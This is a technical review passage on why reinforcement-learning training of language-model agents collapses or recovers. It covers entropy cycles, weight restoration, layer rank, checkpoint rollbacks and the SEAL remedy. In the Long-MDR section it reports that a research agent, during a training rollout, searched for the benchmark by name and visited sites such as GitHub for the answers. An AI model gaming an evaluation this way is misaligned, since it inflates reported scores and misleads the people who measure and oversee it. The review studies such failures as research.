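A broken training pipeline could also explain why no setting reliably improved the web agent. To check this, Gan and colleagues changed only the tasks, keeping the software, reward and training method the same. From 119 MiniWoB tasks, they chose ten on which the supervised agent did better when it sampled its actions at random than when it always took the most probable one. On a line-drawing task, for example, it succeeded in 58% of sampled attempts but never with its most probable actions.

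Five of the six runs on these tasks improved, and the best rose from 20% to 42%, so the pipeline could improve an agent. Some of the gain may come from how the team chose the tasks, because a task picked partly for a low score on a few attempts will tend to score higher after any change to the agent.

The exception occurred at a learning rate of 0.00001, where one run fell to 14% and another, with a different random seed, rose to 38%. Near the threshold, then, the random seed can determine whether the same learning rate improves or harms performance.

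Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO improves an agent only when sampling its actions already succeeds more often than always taking the most probable ones. On the original 11 tasks, sampling succeeded 32–38% of the time, compared with 49% for the most probable actions. Results on the two sets of tasks fit this rule, but the sets also differ in difficulty, so the rule needs testing on tasks matched for difficulty.

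### Restoring groups of weights

Gan and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time to its pre-GRPO values and retested the agent to find out which weights were responsible for the damage. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) used a related technique on four language models, swapping parts between the original and fine-tuned versions to find where the fine-tuned model stores new facts.

The groups were the attention weights, which move information between tokens; the MLP weights, which process each token's information separately; and the embedding, which turns tokens into numbers. As a control, the team restored a random set of as many non-attention weights as there were attention weights, and repeated this 24 times. The table gives success rates in percent on 35 medium-difficulty episodes, on which the supervised agent scored 37.1%.

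| Weights restored | Degraded agent | Collapsed agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Random set, average | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| Random set, 95th percentile | 22.9 | not reported |
| MLP | 40.0 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Embedding | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| All groups | 37.1 | 37.1 |

Restoring either the attention weights or the MLP weights was enough to make the degraded agent work again. Gan and colleagues say this localises the damage to those two parts. But each restoration left the other set of changed weights in place, so the harm seems to come from the combination of changes rather than from either set alone.

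The collapsed agent still failed no matter which single group of weights the team restored. Gan and colleagues interpret this as damage spread across the whole model, although the attention changes and the MLP changes may each have been enough to break the agent. Restoring both the attention and MLP weights while keeping the changed embedding would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report that test. Restoring all groups essentially reloads the supervised agent, so its return to 37.1% is a check on the method, not evidence about the damage.

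The random control is needed because restoring any large set of weights moves the agent closer to its working state. Attention and MLP restoration did much better than the control in the main example, but the control matched only the attention group in number, and the MLP group in models of this design is considerably larger. Results also varied across three degraded checkpoints, where restoration recovered between 33% and 111% of the lost performance. Random sets recovered about 31% on average in the main example, so the weakest of these results may be no better than restoring random weights.

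Larger weight changes did not necessarily do more damage. The embedding changed more than any other group in the degraded agent, yet restoring it had almost no effect. The collapsed agent's weights had changed by only about 0.1% on average. In the run with the KL penalty, the weights changed about twice as much, but the agent kept its original score. This is possible because the penalty limits changes in the model's outputs rather than in its weights.

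### Layer rank and an older theory of collapse

An older explanation for collapse is that the network loses the ability to tell situations apart. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues studied this in PPO agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. They measured the rank of the network's last hidden layer, meaning the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in its activity. Rank declined in five of six games, and performance collapsed in three of them.

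By the end, most neurons in that layer were inactive and the policy gave nearly the same probabilities to its actions in every situation. Entropy was therefore high, although the agent had stopped responding to its observations.

Low rank also defeats clipping. Suppose the layer has only one active neuron, whose value is φ(x) in situation x and φ(y) in situation y. The policy gives action i in situation s a probability proportional to

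exp(θᵢ · φ(s))

Clipping stops the updates from situation x once the action's probability there has risen by the permitted amount. But situations x and y share the weight θᵢ, so if φ(x) and φ(y) have the same sign, updates from y keep raising the action's probability in x beyond that limit. Updates from different situations interfere less in a network with many active neurons.

Moalla and colleagues tested this account by penalising changes in the layer's inputs between one policy and the next. The penalty raised the rank, reduced violations of the clipping limit and prevented the collapse in two games. However, the networks were small and had no attention layers, so the result might not carry over to language models.

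Gan and colleagues provide a partial test. They used effective rank:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ )

Here pₖ is the share of the layer's variation that lies along direction k. The rank is 10 when the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. The table also shows agreement, the share of fixed test situations in which the model's most probable next token was the same as before GRPO. Both were measured with text input, the rank at layer 35, near the model's output, and the agreement at the output itself.

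| Model | Learning rate | Effective rank | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | before GRPO | 9.2 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.000003 | 10.1 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.00001 | 1.2 | 0.07–0.50 |
| 4B | 0.00002 | 13.9 | 0.00 |
| 8B | before GRPO | 13.6 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 0.000003 | 15.1 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 0.00001 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 8B | 0.00002 | 19.6 | 0.00 |

Rank fell in the degraded 4-billion-parameter agent, as the older theory predicts, but rose in the agent that collapsed completely. A low-rank alarm would therefore have missed the worst failure. It would also have gone off needlessly for the 8-billion-parameter model, which lost most of its rank at 0.00001 while its choices barely changed.

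One reason may be that a layer with a low effective rank can still have some variation in many directions. If one direction holds 97% of the variation and 30 others share the remaining 3% equally, the effective rank is about 1.3. By Moalla and colleagues' 99% measure, the same layer would have a rank above 20. The later layers could still use those 30 directions to choose the right action. Applying both measures to the same checkpoints would show whether the two studies' results conflict.

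Unlike the game experiments, the study intervenes on the weights of a language-model agent. It also shows that an agent can collapse without losing rank. Its evidence that rank also tracks improvement is weaker, since rank rose only from 6.9 to 7.1 when success on the ten selected tasks rose from 20% to 42%.

Entropy also differed widely among the collapsed agents, from 0.17 to 9.04. Some produced varied nonsense, while others repeated themselves. The opposite entropy trends in the two coding runs are therefore weak evidence that they collapsed for different reasons.

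### From the location of a fault to its cause

The web-agent study gives the strongest evidence here of a fault in the weights, because the tasks stayed fixed and restoring old weights brought back the score. The evidence from SW1 is less direct because it comes from a second run with different training settings. The logs from *LEGO-RL* rule out several faults outside the weights, but not all.

Even a direct test of the weights applies only to the conditions of that test. For example, the tool-calling agent that scored zero in its training format still worked in plain text. The result also depends on how the agent chooses its tokens. In the web agents trained with a KL penalty, the most probable tokens stayed the same, but entropy rose to between 4.9 and 7.7, equivalent to choosing evenly among at least 130 tokens. These agents passed a test that used only the most probable token, but would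 probably have failed if they had sampled their actions, as agents do during training.

Finding a fault in the weights also doesn't show what caused it. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, silent corruption of the training environment held AppWorld agents to a score of about 47. After the team fixed it, comparable training methods reached 73 to 74 in the same evaluation. The agents trained in the corrupted environment plateaued rather than collapsed, but their weights probably carried the effects of a fault that began outside the policy. Restoring weights would not have revealed the corruption.

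The learning-rate experiments come closer to identifying the cause, since lowering the rate prevented the failure. But a KL penalty also prevented it, so neither result shows which step went wrong. Large updates might damage the weights directly, or they might first make the agent generate bad rollouts, and training on those rollouts then does the damage. Applying the high learning rate to rollouts recorded during a healthy run could distinguish these explanations. If the agent still collapsed, its own bad rollouts would not be necessary for the collapse, though the recorded rollouts would become stale as the weights changed and could introduce their own bias.

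## Household and research agents: which collapses reverse, and which runs can be rescued

Later updates can either repair a fault in the trained weights or worsen it. Some household and shopping agents lost most of their ability and then regained it without any change to the settings. Others' performance stayed near zero until the run ended.

### Entropy that rises and falls in cycles

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop). They used GRPO and GiGPO, a GRPO variant that also compares actions taken from the same environment state. In many runs, entropy fell, rose sharply, subsided and rose again.

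The first fall comes from the agent learning the action format. A good plan written as an invalid action earns no reward, so the early updates mostly teach the agent to write valid actions. The Llama models had already been trained on example rollouts, and their first phase was short or absent.

By then the rollouts resemble each other closely, in the model's internal representations as well as in wording. An update that makes a failed rollout less likely therefore also affects successful ones. Let g be the direction in weight space that makes a rollout more probable, and let cⱼ be the average overlap between rollout j's direction and those of the whole group. One update then changes the group's average log-probability in proportion to

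Σ Aⱼ · cⱼ

Suppose a group has two successes, each with an advantage of +1, and two failures, each with −1. If the overlap is 2 for every rollout, GRPO's advantages cancel and the sum is zero. If the overlap is 2 for the successes and 3 for the failures, the sum is −2, and the rollouts become less likely on average. So besides the rollouts being similar, the failures must have larger gradients. This is plausible for agents, since a failed attempt often runs to the step limit and contains more text.

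Valid rollouts are the most probable ones at this stage, so when they lose probability, the distribution flattens and entropy spikes. The agent then samples more varied rollouts. Because these overlap less, penalizing failed rollouts does less to lower the probability of successful ones. Training makes the successful rollouts more likely again, and entropy falls. But the rollouts also grow more alike, which leads to the next spike.

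The account resembles the likelihood displacement that Deng and colleagues found in search agents, but it also includes a way for the run to recover. Li and colleagues measured the overlaps directly for one eruption in a WebShop run. Before the eruption, failed rollouts overlapped more with the group than successful ones did, and afterwards this difference had largely disappeared. The order of events fits the theory, but something else could have caused both changes.

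Li and colleagues consider these cycles specific to agents, because entropy in single-answer maths usually falls and stays low. However, entropy also rose in *RAGEN*'s bandit game, where the agent acts only once, and in *LongCat-Next*'s training on questions about images.

An agent may not fully recover when its entropy returns to normal. During eruptions, agents repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that did not appear on the page, and these habits often persisted after entropy subsided. An agent that repeats itself can still buy the right product, so the reward reinforces the repetition along with the purchase. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama agent on WebShop, the reward fell to zero after an eruption.

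### SEAL and the run that went from 0% to 79.69%

The remedy, Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning (SEAL), trains the model to represent successful and failed rollouts differently. A small classifier reads the model's representation of each token and predicts whether the token comes from a successful rollout. SEAL adds the classifier's error to the usual loss, so the model learns representations that make this prediction easier. The classifier is used only during training. The table gives success rates on WebShop in percent.

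| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SEAL | GiGPO | GiGPO with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.0 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 73.0 | 81.3 | 71.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 63.3 | 77.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 77.0 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |

The 0% and 79.69% scores come from two separate runs, one without SEAL and one with it from the start, so SEAL did not restore the collapsed weights. The same model reached 75% with GiGPO alone, so it could learn the task without SEAL.

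Li and colleagues repeated the GRPO comparison with three seeds for the two larger models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama agent still gained almost ten points on WebShop, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent gained only 0.8, which is well within the variation between runs. They did not report repeats of the collapsed run.

SEAL also smoothed the entropy curves, which supports the idea that it acts on the eruptions. But an added supervised loss can help for other reasons. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, training on shuffled or random text improved household agents as much as training on correct descriptions did. Running SEAL with randomly assigned success labels would show whether the separation matters.

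### Temporary collapses in household runs

*More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with ten methods that add self-distillation. In self-distillation, a copy of the model receives extra information during training, such as a description of useful skills, and its token probabilities guide the agent, which does not receive it. The team trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with each of the 11 methods, for a total of 33 ALFWorld runs of 100 steps each. Every five steps, they tested the agent on the same 140 games.

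The table shows five runs whose final scores are poor summaries of what happened. The first column names the method and the model size.

| Run | Before the fall | During or after the fall | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOPSD, 4B | 60.0% at step 35 | at most 4.3% from step 45 to step 70 | 79.3% |
| GRPO+OPSD, 4B | 39.3% at step 20 | 0% from step 25 to step 40 | 2.1% |
| OCSD, 4B | 85.0% at step 60 | about 50% on average over the last three tests | 51.4% |
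| RLSD, 2B | 75.0% at step 95 | fell within the last five steps | 46.4% |
| GRPO+OPSD, 2B | 44.3% at step 95 | fell within the last five steps | 21.4% |

AgentOPSD's fall was a collapse by any reasonable definition, yet the run ended at its highest score. An engineer who saw only the last checkpoint would have thought the training was healthy. A rule like the one in *SUN*, which stops a run once its score falls to half its peak, would have ended this run by step 45, before it recovered.

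The two smaller agents' scores dropped by 23 and 29 points between the last two tests. Zhong and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoints eight more times and obtained averages of 22.2% and 46.6%, so the low scores were not due to chance in a single test. But training ended there, so nobody knows whether the agents would have recovered within a few more steps.

In one WebShop run, the 2-billion-parameter OCSD agent recovered within ten steps. It scored 75.0% at step 100, but its average over steps 90, 95 and 100 was only 36.4%, so its scores at steps 90 and 95 must have averaged about 17%. Eight further evaluations of the final checkpoint averaged 75.6%, which confirms the recovery.

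Judging a run by its last checkpoint therefore confuses the quality of the saved weights with the stability of training. Measuring that quality requires evaluating the weights repeatedly, and judging stability requires the whole training curve, including its lowest point after the first peak. Keeping the best checkpoint, as Lin's early-stopping rule does, protects the agent but doesn't show whether training was stable.

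Each method was trained only once per model size and task, so the study cannot show which methods are prone to collapse. Plain GRPO lost no more than 6.4 points from its peak in any of the three ALFWorld runs, but repeat runs might give different results.

The gradient logs were little help in identifying failed runs. Across the study's four benchmarks, nine of 132 runs ended at least 20 points below their peak, and none of the nine had logged an infinite or undefined gradient. Of the 21 runs that had logged one, 18 finished with a score of at least 5. Such gradients were clearly not a point of no return, which is how *RAGEN* describes gradient spikes, but the count excludes large finite spikes.

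### A search agent that failed only under greedy decoding

An agent's score also depends on how it chooses tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the tokens' probabilities. A sampling temperature below 1 shifts probability further towards the likelier tokens.

Zhong and colleagues tested their search agents on 3,125 questions, using greedy decoding during training and sampling at a temperature of 0.4 afterwards. One 2-billion-parameter agent, trained with a method called OVCSD, answered 37.1% of the questions correctly at step 80, but only 4.8%, 0.2%, 12.9% and 1.3% at steps 85, 90, 95 and 100. The agent had collapsed according to the validation curve, but its step-100 checkpoint scored 33.2% with sampling, slightly above GRPO's 32.4%.

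This can happen if the most probable continuation is bad but the good ones are more probable in total. Suppose the agent can begin its turn with one bad word at 3% probability, or with any of 48 good words at 2% each. Greedy decoding always picks the bad word. Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 picks it about 5% of the time. Greedy decoding can also get stuck in a loop that a random token would break. The reported scores do not show which of these happened.

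The web agents trained with a KL penalty probably had the reverse fault and worked only under greedy decoding. Testing a suspect checkpoint with both greedy decoding and sampling takes little time compared with training. If the agent still succeeds when it samples, further training can reinforce those successes, because training rollouts are also sampled.

### Which design choices kept training stable

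In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for settings that prevent collapse. They first made ordinary GRPO more reliable on ALFWorld by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on good rollouts, penalising malformed output and adding a KL penalty. Starting from this recipe, they changed one part of the algorithm at a time. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | What it changes | ALFWorld | WebShop |
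|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | reference | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| CISPO | tolerant clipping | 54.4 | 54.7 |
| SAPO | tolerant clipping | 25.2 | 52.1 |
| GSPO | clips whole responses | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| GiGPO | compares actions from the same state | 81.1 | 56.6 |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | replaces groups with equal outcomes | 49.6 | 46.2 |
| SAMPO | combines the previous three changes | 92.7 | 77.7 |

Clipping mattered most for stability. When a token's probability moves past the clipping limit, CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps its gradient, and SAPO gradually reduces the token's influence. Both methods learned faster than GRPO at first, then collapsed around step 130 on ALFWorld. The gradient norm and the KL divergence exploded, and the share of correctly formatted actions dropped.

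GSPO instead clips on the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response, and it improved steadily.

Wang and colleagues traced the SAPO collapse to responses with negative advantages that the policy had already made much less likely. As the run failed, these responses accounted for a growing share of the tokens outside the normal clipping range. Removing them from the update raised the ALFWorld success rate from 25.2% to 76.9% for SAPO and from 54.4% to 78.9% for CISPO. A stronger KL penalty raised SAPO's success rate only to 48.1% and made CISPO worse.

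*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traced collapses with stale data to the same group of tokens. This agreement makes the diagnosis more convincing, and removing the responses tests it directly. A control that removes the same number of responses at random would make the test stricter.

Dynamic sampling lowered GRPO's scores on both tasks, which seems to contradict the *Dark Room* experiments, where discarding all-fail groups prevented a collapse. The results probably differ because training on failed groups reinforced different behavior. It rewarded an agent for staying where nothing changed in the *Dark Room* runs, whereas in *ARLArena* the format penalty made rewards differ within failed groups, so the agent learned to write valid actions.

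Clipping whole responses seems essential to SAMPO's result. In the table, GiGPO with dynamic sampling but ordinary clipping scored only 60.6% on ALFWorld. SAMPO adds whole-response clipping to that combination and reached 92.7%.

### Rolling back to a checkpoint before the collapse

After a run fails, the simplest rescue is to return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training differently. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* with a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images. Restarting from the beginning would have been slow, because each rollout could last up to 75 turns and generating the 512 rollouts for one step took 25 minutes on average after the first five steps.

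The agent's entropy dropped sharply after step 20, and both its reward and its validation score stopped improving. Tang and colleagues describe a policy that repeated a narrow set of search strategies. Their alarm combines two conditions:

- Average entropy has fallen by at least a set amount over a window of updates.
- The average answer score has changed by no more than a small amount over the same window.

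If both hold for several checks in a row, the software restores the last checkpoint from before the drop. It also restores the optimizer state, which usually contains running averages of recent gradients. Otherwise, gradients from the failed branch would still influence the first new updates. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus, weighted at 0.005, and a learning rate lowered from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

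From step 20, the resumed run recovered its entropy, moved away from the reference model more slowly and achieved a higher validation score than the original continuation. At step 25, it scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of visual web research, with up to 75 turns per question. It scored 35.7% in the final evaluation, which allowed up to 50 turns. Its scores on five other benchmarks ranged from 49.6% to 83.1%.

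The number of turns may not fully explain the gap between 42.3% and 35.7%. The final evaluation blocked websites that contain the benchmark's answers. In one training rollout, the agent had searched for the benchmark by name and visited sites such as GitHub looking for the answer.

The rescue is also a weaker test than the word "rescue" suggests, because the score had plateaued rather than fallen, and the rollback discarded the damaged weights instead of repairing them. Tang and colleagues changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, and the resumed run lasted only five steps. Resuming from step 20 with the original settings would show how much fresh rollouts help on their own.

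*Maco-RL*'s office agent, which broke down again after two of its three rollbacks, shows what can happen if the cause remains.

### Training onward from collapsed weights

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, kept the collapsed model's weights and changed the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write single programs, so it was not an agent. At first, the reward measured only the model's confidence in its own output, and the model learned to give short, confident answers. Within 100 steps, its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and its entropy fell by at least 80%.

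The researchers then trained several checkpoints for 40 more steps with GRPO, using a reward based on real program tests. The table gives percentage accuracy on a set of programming problems for three of the four confidence rewards. GRPO starting from the original model reached 15.4%.

| Confidence reward | GRPO from step 50 | GRPO from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Probability disparity | 14.6 | 14.2 |
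| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |

With GRPO, two of the three late checkpoints nearly caught up with their early counterparts, and their accuracy was still rising. Only the self-certainty checkpoint lagged. Jin and colleagues conclude that GRPO cannot recover the late checkpoints because low entropy leaves too little variety to learn from, but their results fit this only for self-certainty. Even there, entropy does not explain the lag, because all three checkpoints started from about the same entropy, 0.13 to 0.14.

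The self-certainty reward itself may explain this. Apart from a constant, it is the average of −log p over the whole vocabulary, so a model can raise it by making unlikely tokens even less likely. This barely changes entropy. If a useful token's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, its contribution to entropy shrinks by less than 0.01, but the model almost never samples it again. Comparing the probabilities that the three checkpoints assign to correct, fully reasoned solutions would test this explanation.

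The gap between 12.0% and 15.4% is modest, since scores on 279 problems vary by one or two points by chance. Forty steps may also have been too few. The experiment shows that a model can relearn after its entropy has collapsed, but it does not establish that the self-certainty checkpoint could not have recovered.

These collapses were also shallower than the falls to zero in other runs. Even at step 200, the self-certainty model solved 9.3% of the test problems, so GRPO had successful attempts to reinforce.

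### Low entropy before reinforcement learning

A model can be too narrow before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained two coding models on the same worked examples for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. These were again single-answer tasks.

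For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, more supervised training raised the share of problems it solved at the first attempt but made the later reinforcement learning worse. The peak chance of solving a problem within ten attempts during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1% as supervised training increased. The most heavily trained versions also peaked earlier, at step 50 instead of step 250. By step 200, single-attempt success had dropped to 2%, and about 85% of groups had no successful attempt to learn from.

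Before GRPO, entropy was as low as 0.12 in the Qwen versions. It was at least 0.185 in all versions of the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and GRPO did not reverse their ranking. Aphale and Liu therefore recommend rejecting a starting checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18.

The study's correlations do not support its claim that entropy is a better predictor than first-attempt success. The rank correlation with the best later score was +0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for first-attempt success, and a negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same size. Both measures also changed with the amount of supervised training, so the study cannot separate the effect of low entropy from other effects of overtraining. The threshold of 0.18 lies just below the lowest DeepSeek value and needs testing on other models.

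After the most overtrained Qwen model collapsed, neither an entropy bonus nor label smoothing (which discourages near-certain predictions) raised its performance to that of the lightly trained version. *Long-MDR* used a stronger entropy bonus that appeared to work, but applied it to a checkpoint from before the collapse. More randomness helps only if the model still gives reasonable probabilities to useful alternatives.

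### What separates recoverable from terminal cases

The size of the drop in score does not determine whether a run recovers. AgentOPSD's score stayed near zero for at least 25 steps and then recovered, while OCSD's household agent lost a smaller share of its score and stayed low for the rest of its run. Low entropy does not determine recovery either, as results from the code models show.

The clearest difference between collapses that reverse and those that don't is whether the agent still occasionally succeeds in its training rollouts. Five WebShop agents in Zhong and colleagues' study had no successes in the last 20 training steps and used nearly all of their 15 permitted actions each time. Before training, they had succeeded between 2% and 8% of the time. Without a success, GRPO is close to the zero-gradient deadlock of Dou's agent, and none of the five recovered.

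Occasional success is not enough for recovery if the cause of the collapse is still present. The 4-billion-parameter GRPO+OPSD agent succeeded in 7.1% of its training rollouts over the last 20 steps. In groups of eight, that would give about 45% of groups a learning signal, yet the agent did not recover. Its extra distillation gradient did not depend on the teacher's scores, so it may have kept making the policy worse. The code models that nearly caught up still solved some problems, and the reward that had damaged them was gone.

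AgentOPSD recovered without any such change. A cycle like the one Li and colleagues describe could explain this, since greater variety would by itself weaken the harmful updates, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would be to save the weights at the lowest point, measure success over several thousand sampled attempts, and resume training several times with and without the suspected cause. If only the runs without it recovered, the damage was reversible and the suspected cause was keeping performance low.
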